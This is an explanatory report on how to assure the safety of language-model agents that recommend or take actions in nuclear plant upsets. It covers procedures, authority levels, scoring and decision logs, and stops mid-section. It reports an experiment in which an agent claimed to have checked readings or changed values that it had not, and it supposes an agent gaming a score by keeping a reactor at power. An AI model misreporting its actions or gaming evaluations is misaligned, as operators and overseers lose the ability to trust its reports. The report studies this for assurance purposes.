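# Safety assurance of language-model agents that recommend or take actions during nuclear plant upsets

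## How control rooms handle plant upsets, and where a language-model agent would fit

An upset, or abnormal scenario, at a nuclear power plant is a departure from normal operation, up to and including an emergency, that operators must respond to. They follow written, branching procedures, often under time pressure. Researchers have begun to connect large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, to reactor simulators and laboratory test rigs, and to let them explain, recommend or carry out steps in the response. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that others can examine, that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. How control rooms handle upsets today determines what that evidence would have to cover.

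### A loss of feedwater

The most common type of power reactor is the pressurised water reactor. Pumps drive water through its core at a pressure high enough to prevent bulk boiling, and the hot water then flows through steam generators, where it heats a separate secondary circuit. The teaching text *Primary Systems* describes a reactor with four coolant loops, each with one steam generator. The water on the secondary side boils, and the steam drives the turbine. Pumps send water, called feedwater, back into the steam generators to replace what has boiled off.

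If feedwater stops, the steam generators dry out and the core loses its normal way of shedding heat. A reactor trip (a rapid shutdown by inserting the control rods) greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the fuel keeps giving off decay heat long afterwards. Plants therefore have additional pumps for auxiliary, or emergency, feedwater. At most pressurised water reactors, one of these pumps runs on steam so that water still reaches the steam generators when the plant has lost electrical power, as the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International explains.

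Operators usually learn of an upset from an alarm or a drifting reading. They turn to the procedure for that alarm and check their other instruments to work out what has failed: a pump, a valve, the power supply to either, or only the gauge. This diagnosis leads them to an abnormal operating procedure. *Operating and Emergency Operating Procedures* (2014), a draft chapter of the plant review guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), distinguishes abnormal from emergency procedures by what triggers them. Abnormal procedures are for bringing a reading back into its normal range before the condition grows into an emergency. Emergency procedures apply once an event pushes plant readings past the limits at which automatic protection acts.

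The protection system enforces those limits. It is independent of the operators and the computers that help them, and it trips the reactor and starts safety systems when a reading crosses a set value. *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1984), an emergency procedure from one US plant, lists these values. The reactor trips if the water in a steam generator falls to about 18 per cent of the narrow-range gauge, if coolant pressure rises to 2,385 pounds per square inch or falls to 1,945, and on more than a dozen other conditions. Newer designs leave more to automatic equipment. The AP1000 reactor needs no operator action for the first 72 hours after an accident, according to *Emergency Response Guideline Development* (Storrick, 2007), a report for the reactor maker Westinghouse, although its operators still play an important part in limiting the consequences.

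After a trip, the operators of a Westinghouse plant open emergency procedure E-0, which they use to verify that the automatic protection worked and then to find the right recovery procedure. The left column of each page gives the action and the response the operators should see, and the right column gives what to do if they do not see it. In step 1 of the 1984 version, they confirm the trip from the rod-bottom lights, the open trip breakers and a falling neutron count. If they cannot confirm it, they trip the reactor by hand, and if it still will not trip, they go to a different procedure. In step 16, they verify a total emergency feedwater flow of more than 470 gallons a minute to at least two steam generators. If they cannot establish that flow, even by starting pumps by hand, they go to FR-H.1, the procedure for a lost heat sink.

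At step 27, or earlier if they leave E-0 before then, the operators also begin to monitor the critical safety functions. These are the conditions that they must keep up to prevent a release of radioactivity. Westinghouse's *Design Process of the Farley Status Tree Monitoring System Displays*, written for the Farley plant in Alabama, ranks six of them:

1. subcriticality (the nuclear chain reaction stays shut down)
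2. core cooling
3. heat sink (somewhere for the heat to go)
4. integrity of the coolant system
5. containment
6. inventory of coolant

The operators, or a computer on their behalf, work through a short decision tree for each function that ends in one of four grades: satisfied, not satisfied, severe challenge or jeopardy. If the grade is severe challenge or jeopardy, the operators must stop the procedure they are following, check that the grade is accurate and start the procedure that restores the function. If the grade is not satisfied, they may choose whether to switch procedures.

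This second layer protects against a wrong diagnosis. A procedure written for a particular event is the quickest way to recover, but only if the operators have identified the event correctly. One aim of NRC's *Task HF4*, a programme to improve plant procedures, was to let operators control an upset without first diagnosing what started it.

A simulator study that the NRC published in 2016 shows the whole sequence with licensed crews, and how a single misleading instrument can disrupt it. Four crews, working in a replica of a plant's control room, lost all three main feedwater pumps at full power. The protection system would have tripped the reactor on low steam-generator level within 50 to 60 seconds. Trainers expect crews to trip it by hand before that, and all four did, after 29 to 51 seconds. Of the four auxiliary pumps, one oversped and was wrecked, one seized and one sheared its shaft.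 The last started and showed full flow, but the water never reached a steam generator because someone had left open a recirculation valve that had no indicator in the control room. The plant already met the conditions for the lost-heat-sink procedure, but because of the misleading flow reading, the plant computer did not show the red warning that would normally send a crew there.

The crews had to infer from the steam generators' falling levels that the flow reading was wrong. Once the level in two steam generators drops below half of the wide-range gauge, the procedure calls for "feed and bleed", in which safety pumps push water into the reactor's coolant circuit while relief valves let hot coolant out. The crews began this between 10 and 17 minutes after the trip, well within the study's 45-minute limit. If they had waited for the automatic trip, the limit would have been only 13 minutes,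 presumably because a reactor left at power boils off water that the crew will need later. At their actual pace, two of the four crews would have missed that limit.

The protection system could shut this reactor down and start the auxiliary pumps, but it could not detect the open valve and did not start feed and bleed. The same system, with the same limits, would back up an agent that took over some of the operators' work.

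### The crew and the procedure

A typical crew at the plant in that study has a shift manager, a unit supervisor, a shift technical advisor and three reactor operators. The reactor operators watch the panels and work the controls, which only licensed staff may operate under US rules. The unit supervisor usually reads out the procedure and directs the operators, and the shift manager is in overall charge. The technical advisor gives a second opinion from an engineering perspective and need not be in the control room. In the feedwater scenario, the advisor started elsewhere and could arrive within five minutes of a call. Staff out in the plant move valves by hand when the crew telephones them.

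Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, divide the work of such a crew into a cycle in which the operators read the current state, compare it with the procedure, judge which branch applies, act, and verify the result. In the procedure the team used, step 2.3 checks whether feedwater flow has been restored. If it has, the procedure ends; otherwise, the operators go to step 3.1. Park and colleagues point out that operators can interpret the same procedure differently. The false flow reading in the NRC study would also make this yes-or-no check hard to answer.

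A crew divides the cycle among several people, so one of them may catch another's slip. The crew also has to handle many possible routes through a procedure. In *Data-Driven Reduced-Order Models of Control Room Procedural Execution*, Karnik, Kim and colleagues (2026) took one emergency procedure with 36 main steps and varied seven yes-or-no plant conditions, such as whether the emergency diesel generators start by themselves. Of the 128 possible combinations, 96 are physically possible, and each of these produced its own path through the steps, so a trial of an agent on one upset tests only one path. The paths had much in common, since a small number of patterns accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. The real variety must be greater, because the team assumed an operator who never departs from the text and left out transfers into other procedures.

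### How a language-model agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, supplies it with plant data and carries out the commands in its output. Each command names a tool, which is a small software function such as "read this gauge" or "set this valve", and the values to use with it.

The model also needs the plant's procedures, which it cannot be relied on to know from its general training. Supplying every procedure at every turn would be slow and make the relevant step hard to find, so the program looks up the passage that applies and adds it to the model's input, a process called retrieval. Park and colleagues make the lookup more exact by storing the procedure as a graph. Its nodes represent steps, conditions and pieces of equipment, and its links show what leads to what. At step 2.3, the program can then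 supply that step, its two branches and the relevant flow indicator.

On each pass through their prototype, the program reads the state of the simulator and finds the current step in the graph. It sends both to the model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash), along with a list of available actions. The model returns a short record in JSON, a standard data format, that gives the type of action, its target, a value if one is needed, and a rationale. Separate code checks the record before the program acts on it. In a test of this code, a command to set the feedwater control valve to 1 passed and one to set it to 1.5 failed, because the valve accepts only values from 0 to 1. If a command passes, the program applies it to the simulator, reads the new state, logs both and starts again.

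The loop resembles the operators' cycle, except that the model compares the state with the procedure and judges the branch internally, then outputs the resulting command without showing those steps. Park and colleagues store the model's rationale but do not treat it as a true account of how the model reached its choice, so it does not reliably show the steps either. The loop also depends on which readings the agent receives. In the NRC scenario, an agent that received the flow from the last auxiliary pump but not the steam-generator levels would have had no grounds for doubting the flow reading.

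### Four levels of authority

The harm a wrong output can do depends largely on which people or systems can stop it before it affects the plant. We therefore distinguish four levels of authority for the agent.

At the lowest level, the model only explains. In the feedwater case, it might point out that the pump shows full flow while the level keeps falling, and that an open recirculation valve would account for both. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, report on an assistant of this type at two gas-fired plants. Fixed software finds the relevant control logic, and the model is used only to explain that evidence and, as a fallback, to classify the operator's question. Fu and Gabriel warn that a wrong explanation of the cause can still mislead the people responding to an incident.

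A model that recommends proposes the next step, such as a transfer to FR-H.1, while a person decides and acts. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a laboratory example. A program turned sensor values into sentences for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which guided an operator in bringing the test rig from idle to power generation. When the situation was ambiguous, the model asked for more information. The prompt included the rig's temperature limits, 80°C for the coolant loops and 200°C for the heaters. Limits in a prompt influence a model's recommendations but do not ensure that the recommendations stay within them.

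When an agent acts after approval, it prepares the command, for example to open the relief valves for feed and bleed, and software carries it out once a person agrees. The agent's level of autonomy can change during an upset. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a system for the simulated control room of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor that estimates the operator's workload and the chance of human error as events unfold. When the estimated risk passes a threshold, the system may only make suggestions, which a person has to approve.

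At the highest level, the agent acts alone. The prototype of Park and colleagues does this in a simulator, where code checks the model's commands before they reach the simulated valve, but no person does. A check that a proposed action must pass before it is carried out is called a gate. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger gate for process plants, in which a set of formal rules or a simulation tests every recovery action before it reaches the equipment. Such a system belongs at this level, rather than with those that act "after approval", because its approval comes from software that can only test for what its designers thought of.

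### Why assurance is hard

Engineers can check ordinary control software by finding a specific line, such as the one that compares steam-generator level with its limit, reading it, and testing it just above and just below that limit. The same inputs always give the same result. A language model has no such line to read or test, and the same inputs can give different results.

A language-model agent can give different commands for the same plant state, because the model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones. One successful run is therefore weak evidence about the next. Xiao and colleagues regard this randomness as the primary challenge in bringing agents into nuclear control rooms. Designers can reduce it by giving the model less to do. Fu and Gabriel first had a model choose, step by step, among eight ways of searching the plant's control logic, then replaced this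 process with fixed search plans. In a comparison on 40 questions, the fixed plans found the same items on every repetition and ran about three times faster. But this worked because the designers could write the plans in advance, which is harder for an upset that nobody foresaw.

Language models also sometimes hallucinate, producing steps that are fluent, correctly formatted and false. In a control room, the dangerous errors are the plausible ones, such as a real valve in the wrong loop or a real step from a procedure that does not apply. The wording does not reveal these mistakes, and an operator who has only a few minutes may not have time to trace each step back to its source.

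The remaining difficulty is that nobody can read a model's decision rule the way an engineer reads control logic. The rule is spread over billions of numerical weights set by training rather than by a written specification. Reviewers can study what the model did in tested cases, but they need another kind of argument to draw conclusions about untested ones, and people who have thought about the problem disagree about what that argument should be.

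One view is that an agent should be trusted if it brings the reactor to a safe final state across many simulated upsets. Another is that bad decisions can still end well, so evaluators should record every action and check it against the plant state and the procedure at the moment the agent chose it. Some designers would rather rely less on the model's judgement, by fixing in advance the actions it may select and requiring each one to pass a check before it is carried out. The most cautious position is that the agent should only advise, and a licensed operator should decide what to do and work the controls.

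## The case for judging an agent by the plant's final state

A pressurised water reactor can usually reach a given power level in several ways. Its control rods absorb neutrons and move in groups called banks. To go from full power to 80 per cent, an operator might insert one bank, insert a different bank by a different distance, move two banks together, or move one after the other. An evaluator who treats one of these methods as the correct answer will mark an agent down for choosing another, even if that method also brings the reactor to 80 per cent. One argument for judging an agent by the plant's final state is that it avoids this problem.

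### Why score the result

*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) expresses the argument mathematically, using F(a) for the outcome that the reactor's physics produces from a command a. An imitation score measures the distance between a and a reference command. An outcome score depends only on whether F(a) falls within a tolerance band around the target. Many different commands can pass on outcome, including ones that score poorly on imitation because they are far from the reference.

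Imitation can even favour commands that fail. Suppose half of the reference commands insert only bank 1 and the other half insert only bank 2. The command with the smallest average squared distance from them inserts both banks part of the way. None of the reference commands does this, and doing so may leave the reactor at the wrong power.

Another argument for judging the final state is that radioactivity escapes when fuel overheats or a barrier breaks, whether or not anyone's actions matched a reference. A simulator calculates these conditions from the physics, so the result does not vary with the grader. Experts who grade individual actions may well disagree, just as operators can over a procedure.

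A simulator also holds the true state of the simulated plant, even when instrument readings are wrong. In the NRC's feedwater scenario, an evaluator with access to the simulator's variables could see that the pump's flow reading was misleading.

### A small model that moves control rods

Lee and colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois, tested the idea on changes of reactor power. They started from SmolLM2, a tiny, freely available language model with 360 million parameters. Each training example was a short string of numbers giving the starting power, the target power, and a position, start time and speed for each of two rod banks. KOMODO, an open-source simulator of a pressurised water reactor, generated sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

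The team trained the model in two stages. The first used only the rod commands, so that the model learned what a valid command looks like. The second added the power levels, so that the model learned which commands go with which change in power. When the team skipped the first stage, the model almost never reached the target.

The team tested each trained model on 2,000 new cases. A program passed the model's command unaltered to KOMODO, which calculated the reactor's response and returned the final power. The error was the gap between final and target power, as a percentage of the target. The model issued one command per case and could not correct it, although the team call this "closed-loop" execution.

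| Training scenarios | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

The variance of the error fell about 500-fold between the smallest training set and the largest. With the largest set, 53 of the 2,000 runs still missed the target by more than 5 per cent, and in nearly all of these the model moved both banks at once. Moving both banks at once worked in only 23 of 75 attempts.

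The same experiment gives the best evidence against scoring by imitation. In examples where only bank 1 should move, the model's position for that bank was off by an average of 26 steps, out of a range of 180, after training on 1,000 scenarios and by 27 steps after training on 100,000. Some other errors shrank modestly. An evaluator who looked only at the distance from the reference would have concluded that the extra data made little difference, even though it had turned a model that usually missed the target into one that nearly always hit it.

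Lee and colleagues give more weight to another finding. They had balanced the training data so that bank 1 alone, bank 2 alone and both together each moved in about 30 per cent of examples, and the two moved one after the other in the remaining 10 per cent. But the model trained on the most data moved bank 2 alone in 76.1 per cent of runs, and only one bank in 96.1 per cent. Bank 2 started partly inserted, where a small movement has a large effect on power, while bank 1 started fully withdrawn. The team conclude that the model had learned the most reliable strategy on its own, much as operators do.

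Some evidence supports this. The team trained another version on two starting arrangements, the original and one with the banks' positions swapped. After the swap, the share of runs that moved bank 1 alone rose from 18.4 to 41.4 per cent, so the choice does depend on where the rods are. But the model trained on only 1,000 scenarios already moved bank 2 alone in 78 per cent of runs, while missing the 5 per cent band in most of them. It seems unlikely that this model acquired the preference by learning what works.

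The model learned to reproduce example strings, as language models normally do, and its training did not reward success. The simulator generated the examples and graded the finished model. "Outcome-based" therefore describes how the team scored the model better than how it learned. This hardly matters on the final-state view, which bases trust in the agent on its results and not on how it produced them.

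The results depend on the test conditions. The model trained on only one arrangement came within 1 per cent of the target in 92.0 per cent of runs. The version trained on both arrangements did so in 67.3 per cent of runs from the original positions and 58.4 per cent from the swapped ones, and its worst run from the swapped positions missed the target by 21.2 per cent.

The team also tried a second simulator, PyRK, which treats the whole core as a single point. They retrained the model on 10,000 PyRK scenarios, with commands of two numbers instead of six, and it came within 1 per cent of the target in more than 94 per cent of runs. They describe this as transfer, though the retraining means that only the method carried over.

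Lee and colleagues also ran two simple control formulas on the original task for comparison. One came within 5 per cent of the target in 40.7 per cent of runs. The other, whose settings were adjusted to the size and direction of the change, did so in 75.8 per cent. They caution that neither formula represents modern reactor control, so the comparison does not show that a language model is the best tool for the job.

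The paper also states the limits of its results. The model makes one move, from a known starting condition, in a plant where everything works. The tests did not include faulty sensors or worn rod drives, and the model does not indicate how confident it is in a command. The paper claims reliability on cases like those sampled, distinguishes this from safety in a real plant, and presents the model as one component of a larger system with its own verification, monitoring and backup. The task was to change power on request, which is not an upset, so the experiment supports outcome scoring as a method more than it supports any agent for emergencies.

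### Agents on a training simulator

Experiments at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) come closer to an operator's work. In *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave an agent two tasks. The first was to deal with an abnormal concentration of boron. Operators dissolve boron in the coolant to absorb neutrons, so a drift in its concentration affects the reactor's power. For this task, the agent had plant documents and a separate module that predicts how the plant will behave. The second task was to write, without further training, a new procedure modelled on one in the manual.

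Cha (2026) reports success rates of 96.67 per cent for abnormal situations and 100 per cent for creating procedures in slides for a later study, *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*. The simulator, which the International Atomic Energy Agency distributes for teaching, was a simplified model of a small pressurised water reactor. Cha does not give the number of trials or define success for either rate. The 96.67 per cent rate would fit 29 successes in 30 runs, but that is only a guess from the arithmetic.

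The missing definition matters most for the procedures. A simulator can measure the final power after a rod command, but a written procedure has no effect on the plant until somebody carries it out. Unless the team ran each new procedure and scored the plant afterwards, a person or a program must have judged the text, which outcome scoring is supposed to avoid. We therefore cannot treat the 100 per cent as a measure of plant outcomes.

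*Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025), another study from the institute, reports 10 successes in 10 runs on each of two simple upsets, a control rod out of position and reactor power at 102 per cent. A run counted as a success if an alert appeared, the agent reported to the operator, it waited for the operator's approval before acting, it then carried out its plan, and the incident closed. Most of these conditions concern the conduct of the run. Even the closing of the incident was weak evidence about the plant, because the software closed it straight after carrying out the plan, with no separate stage to reread the values and check whether they had recovered.

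An earlier experiment on the same simulator shows why scoring outcomes appeals to engineers. In *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*, Lee, Kim and Yu (2025) found that their agent sometimes reported checking a reading or changing a value when it had done neither. Anyone relying on the agent's account would have been misled, but the simulated plant's state would still show whether a valve had moved.

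The same team also simulated a break in a steam line. Their agent diagnosed the fault and began to cool the reactor down, but the cooldown failed, which they attribute to limitations of the simulator. They still take the run as evidence that the agent can recognise the need for a shutdown and respond. An evaluator who looked strictly at the final state would have recorded a failure and then had to decide whether to blame the agent or the simulator.

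According to Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System*, the boron study acknowledged hallucination, randomness and a lack of rigorous formal verification as limitations of agents of this kind. Han and colleagues add that the earlier agent acted only on an operator's command and did very little checking afterwards.

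### Final power or the whole path

The outcome argument treats commands as equally good if they produce the same final power, but final power is only one measurement at one moment. Coolant temperature and pressure rise and fall before the reactor settles, and the fuel may come closer to its limits than the last reading suggests. A reactor that overshoots before settling at 80 per cent gets the same score as one that goes there directly. Two reactors can also sit at 80 per cent with different control rod banks inserted, which spreads the power differently through the core.

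In the rod experiment, the only plant quantity scored was final power. KOMODO gives no access to the plant's state during a transient, so the team could not have scored how temperature or pressure changed along the way. Commands also had to stay within the physical limits of the rod drives, but the scoring did not include plant-specific operating rules. Lee and colleagues list margins to thermal limits and the distribution of power through the core among the topics for future work.

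The KAERI studies do not fill this gap. Han and colleagues scored the response steps and the closing of the incident. In the steam-line break experiment, the team plotted neutron power over time, which is part of the path, but set no pass mark for it. The boron study published success rates without a criterion for success, so the rates cannot show that temperature, pressure and rod position stayed within limits throughout.

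An evaluator can also score the plant's physical state throughout a run, not just at the end, without considering which actions produced it. Alhazmi (2026) did this for a simulated chemical plant in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*. A run succeeded only if the plant operated for 48 hours without reactor pressure, reactor temperature or the level in any of three vessels crossing its shutdown limit. The simulator checked these limits against the plant's true state rather than its noisy instrument readings.

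Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different instrument noise. Ordinary automatic control kept the plant within its limits in 24 of the 39 runs. When a language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5) supervised the same controls, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39. Scoring the plant's path during a run also allows comparison of runs that all pass. In the 15 runs where the plant had exceeded its limits under ordinary control, peak reactor pressure averaged 2,774 kilopascals under the language model and 2,797 under a more advanced conventional controller, against a limit of 3,000.

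This is a much stronger form of the view, and most of it would carry over to a reactor. Evaluators could follow the critical safety functions through the whole run, since plant computers already grade them. But they would have to stop counting an orderly shutdown as a failure. Alhazmi counted it as one because stopping a chemical plant is costly and many accidents happen during shutdowns and restarts. In a loss of feedwater, tripping the reactor early is the right response, and an agent that kept it at power to score well would be dangerous.

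Choosing what to measure is therefore a judgement about safety. A simulator can apply a criterion without relying on anyone's opinion, but someone has to choose the criterion. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests agents that handle faults in a simulated acetone plant, uses different measures again, reporting plant stops and their cost. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in plant stops, at a cost of $399,000. With agents whose actions had to pass a check, the number of stops fell to between 5 and 8, and the plant recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss. Those figures are useful to the owner of a chemical plant, but money saved is not a suitable basis for licensing a reactor operator.

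Alhazmi also replaced the language model with a fixed table of rules that reacted to alarms. The table kept the plant within its limits just as well, but it named the right cause in only 2 of the 15 runs that ordinary control had lost, while the language model named it at some point in all 15. Judged strictly by the plant's final state, the two are equally good, and the table would be the sensible choice because it is cheaper and easier to inspect.

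That is a reasonable answer for the upsets in the test. Switching on protective controls that engineers had already built could solve every upset that threatened a shutdown, and Alhazmi accepts that an upset with no ready-made remedy would be a harder test. A correct diagnosis might make the difference there, and scores from the easier upsets would not show that. Park and colleagues object more broadly that a scenario's outcome cannot fully explain safety.

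## The case for checking and recording every action

An evaluator who sees only the plant's final state can give the same score to an agent that responded correctly and one that made mistakes. Suppose two agents respond to a simulated loss of feedwater, and both runs end with the reactor shut down and water flowing again. One agent noticed the falling steam-generator levels, followed the right branch of the procedure and confirmed that its remedy had worked. The other misread the levels and skipped a step, and the water flow returned only because a pump started automatically.

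Park and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the firm Circular Water Solution, argue that safety in an upset depends on how the operator or agent reads the plant's state, which step it follows, what it does and how the plant responds. If so, evaluators need to score each action (action-level evaluation), which requires a full ordered record of the states and actions in a run (a trajectory).

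The team had earlier built an advisory tool, BuildLink, which answered operators' questions using a graph of a procedure linked to another graph built from more than 600 incident reports that US plants had filed with the NRC. The operator still decided and acted, so Park and colleagues thought it enough for the tool to explain the basis for its answers. When a model acts for itself, each choice changes the plant, and an investigator also needs to know why the model took that action given the state of the plant.

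### Roots in human reliability analysis

Engineers faced the same problem with human operators long before language models. Human reliability analysis, the study of how likely people are to make errors when running a hazardous system, treats their work as a series of actions that can each go wrong. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, traces the field to a 1962 talk by Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories. Swain developed his Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) for nuclear weapons assembly. By 1975 he had adapted it to power plants, and the final handbook appeared in 1983.

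An analyst using THERP breaks a task into small steps and works out what could go wrong at each. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, do this for the response to a small leak of reactor coolant. One row of their table covers two valves that operators open from the control room. It lists the procedure step, the equipment, the action, the location of the switches and the likely errors, which are choosing the wrong switch and turning the right one the wrong way. Another column is for the indication that shows the operator whether an action has worked.

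The analyst then arranges the possible errors on a branching diagram, assigns each a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path. If a task has 20 independent steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the chance of completing all of them correctly is about 98 per cent.

THERP also separates an error from its consequences. The 1980 draft of the handbook, published by the NRC, gives the example of an operator who spills coffee. If the coffee lands on the floor, the plant is unaffected, but the spill is still an error because it could have damaged the control panel. The draft calls this a "no-cost error" and treats it as a signal to take preventive action. An evaluator who looked only at the plant's final state would miss that signal.

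The draft distinguishes errors of omission, which are failures to do something required, from errors of commission, which are wrong actions. Errors of commission include performing a step incorrectly, out of order, or at the wrong time, and doing something that nobody called for. The draft says the method is weakest on this last kind, because analysts cannot anticipate every unwanted thing a person might do. They surely cannot do so for language models either, which is a good reason to record what an agent does and not rely only on a list of expected errors.

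THERP covers slips, such as reaching for the wrong switch. But *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) points out that the method does not look for situations that might lead a crew to take an unsafe action deliberately. The NRC developed another method, A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), partly to fill this gap. In ATHEANA, an unsafe action is one that staff take wrongly, or fail to take when needed, and that leaves the plant less safe. Analysts search for the combinations of plant conditions and influences on the crew that make such actions more likely.

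The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) includes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island among its examples. Auxiliary feedwater was unavailable for a time, and a relief valve had stuck partly open. The instrument readings led the operators to believe that the reactor's coolant system was full, so they stopped all safety injection, the emergency supply of water to the reactor. They kept to this decision even as other indications showed the plant getting worse. An investigator could learn what the operators did from a record of switch positions, but would also need the readings they saw to understand why.

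An NRC advisory committee welcomed the method's attention to context in 1999 but found that its way of estimating probabilities still needed significant work. Practice has been slow to follow. In a 2017 survey of nuclear plants and related organisations, only 4 of the 17 that answered the question explicitly modelled errors of commission made after an upset had begun, along with their effects. Reviewers of language-model agents therefore cannot borrow a settled method from the analysis of human operators.

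### From a procedure to a list of permitted actions

Human reliability analysts divide tasks into small actions, mostly to predict errors before they happen. Park and colleagues divide the record of a run in the same way, using the graph that supplies the agent with its current step. The graph's condition nodes hold thresholds, branches and the criteria for completing a step, and its equipment nodes include components, controls, indicators and alarms.

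Building the graph takes substantial work. Many older procedures exist only on paper, and Karnik, Boring and colleagues report that complex layouts, deeply nested steps and inconsistent formatting make these procedures hard to convert into a form a computer can use. Conversion errors matter because the program uses the graph both to limit the agent's choices and to interpret them afterwards.

The agent chooses from a constrained action space, a fixed list of action types, targets and values. The prototype has 25 action definitions, including starting or stopping a component, adjusting a control valve, choosing a branch, advancing to the next step and ending the scenario. Park and colleagues chose this level of detail because a list of mouse clicks would mean little to a reviewer, while a single action for each procedure step could hide several separate operations. A person can understand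 an action such as "Set the feedwater control valve to 1", and a simulator can carry it out.

Park and colleagues divide the agent's loop into sense, select, validate, act and log stages. The validation code checks whether the action's type and value are allowed and whether the simulator can carry out the action in its current state. Stricter designs also test whether an action is safe or predict its consequences. Park and colleagues' code converts the action's target to a standard name from the list. If the log keeps only that name, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model named something else.

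The program records rejected proposals as well as accepted ones. Otherwise, an agent that repeatedly proposed dangerous actions and was blocked each time could leave the same record as one that never proposed any.

### What the log records

Each proposed action produces one record in what Park and colleagues call a decision-path log. It has 13 fields:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| `scenario_time` | Places the action in time |
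| `procedure_step` | Places the action in the procedure |
| `selected_action` | Gives the type of action the agent proposed |
| `action_target` | Identifies what the agent wanted to act on |
| `action_value` | Gives the setting, if the action needs one |
| `current_step` | Links the action to a position in the procedure graph |
| `graph_allowed_actions` | Lists the actions that the graph made available there |
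| `accepted` | Separates accepted actions from rejected attempts |
| `validation_result` | Gives the result of the check |
| `rejection_reason` | Explains why an action failed the check |
| `state_before_action` | Shows the plant's condition before the action |
| `state_after_action` | Shows its condition afterwards, for accepted actions only |
| `reasoning` | Stores the agent's own explanation |

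Park and colleagues treat the last field, the model's explanation, only as auxiliary information. A model produces its explanation the same way it produces its command, by generating likely text, and nothing ensures that the explanation matches how the model chose the command. The explanation might cite a low flow reading that did not affect the choice. It might also describe a check that never happened, as the agent in one of the KAERI experiments sometimes did.

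The team instead base their analysis on the procedure context, the validation result, and the plant's state before and after the action. The graph, the checking code and the simulator supply these records, so the model cannot fabricate them. An investigator can still test the model's explanation against them. For example, if the explanation for opening a valve is that flow was low, the saved state shows whether it was.

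Park and colleagues want to know how the agent interpreted the plant's state, but they do not trust the only field that describes the interpretation directly. Branch choices provide some of this information indirectly. An agent that answers "no" at step 2.3 commits to the judgement that flow has not returned, and a reviewer can compare that answer with the recorded state. Designers could require more such answers, for instance by making the agent report which steam-generator levels are falling before it may choose a remedy.

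### Six sample records

The team tested the software with a procedure graph of 99 nodes and 85 links. A test script produced two actions that passed and four that the team intended to fail:

| Step | Proposed action | Result | Effect or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Advance the procedure | Accepted | Current step changed to 1.2 |
| 1.2 | Trip the reactor | Rejected | Not linked to the current procedure context |
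| 2.2 | Set feedwater control valve to 1 | Accepted | Valve changed to 1 |
| 2.2 | Set feedwater control valve to 1.5 | Rejected | Value must be between 0 and 1 |
| 2.3 | Choose branch FALSE | Rejected | No valid transition in the graph |
| 2.3 | Choose branch MAYBE | Rejected | Branch must be TRUE or FALSE |

The range check on valve commands can reject an impossible setting, but it can't establish that a possible one is safe. The code correctly rejected a setting of 1.5. A setting of 1, presumably fully open, is possible but may still be wrong, because too much cold feedwater can overfill a steam generator and cool the reactor too quickly. The only effect listed for the accepted command is that the valve moved, and the NRC's feedwater scenario showed that water may still not be reaching the steam generators. A reviewer would need to check the steam generator levels in later records to see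 whether the command had helped.

The rejected trip raises a more serious problem, because the rule that stops an agent from shutting down the reactor for no reason would also block a necessary trip if the graph did not link one to the current step. An early manual trip gave the crews in the NRC study much more time to restore cooling. If the code blocked an agent's early trip, the protection system would still trip the reactor, but later. An investigator could at least see from the log that the agent had tried, and so trace the fault to the rule or the graph.

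The FALSE branch may reveal a fault of this kind. In the written procedure, operators go to step 3.1 if feedwater flow has not returned. If FALSE stands for that answer, the graph was missing a route that the procedure contains, and an agent that judged the plant correctly would be stuck. The link count also suggests gaps. Connecting all 99 nodes takes at least 98 links, but the graph has only 85, so it must be in at least 14 separate pieces. Some of these gaps may be harmless in a prototype. The team presumably knew that the route to step 3.1 was unavailable, since they meant the attempt to fail.

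Rejecting MAYBE makes sense for software that must choose a definite branch. But uncertainty is sometimes the correct response to a misleading gauge, so a practical system would need other actions to take when the agent is unsure, such as comparing the gauge with a second instrument or asking a person to inspect a valve.

These records test the logging software. Park and colleagues do not offer them as evidence that the agent performs well or follows procedures, and they did not measure the quality of its actions, how often it complied with the procedure or whether it improved safety margins. They also leave to future work a full check of each action against the current step, its branch condition and its purpose. Such a check matters because, for the rejected trip, the code could establish that the graph did not link a trip to step 1.2, but not whether the plant needed one.

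Timing is another unsolved problem. A real plant keeps changing while the model prepares its answer, so the state saved before an action may be out of date when the command takes effect. The team say that delays, synchronisation and events that arrive out of order need further testing. They also propose comparing the paths taken by human operators, agents, and operators with AI advice, which would show where their decisions diverge even when the final results are the same.

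### What a full score would need

To turn a log into a score, an evaluator needs a standard for judging each action. THERP's categories of error supply much of it, and a loss of feedwater shows what the parts would look like:

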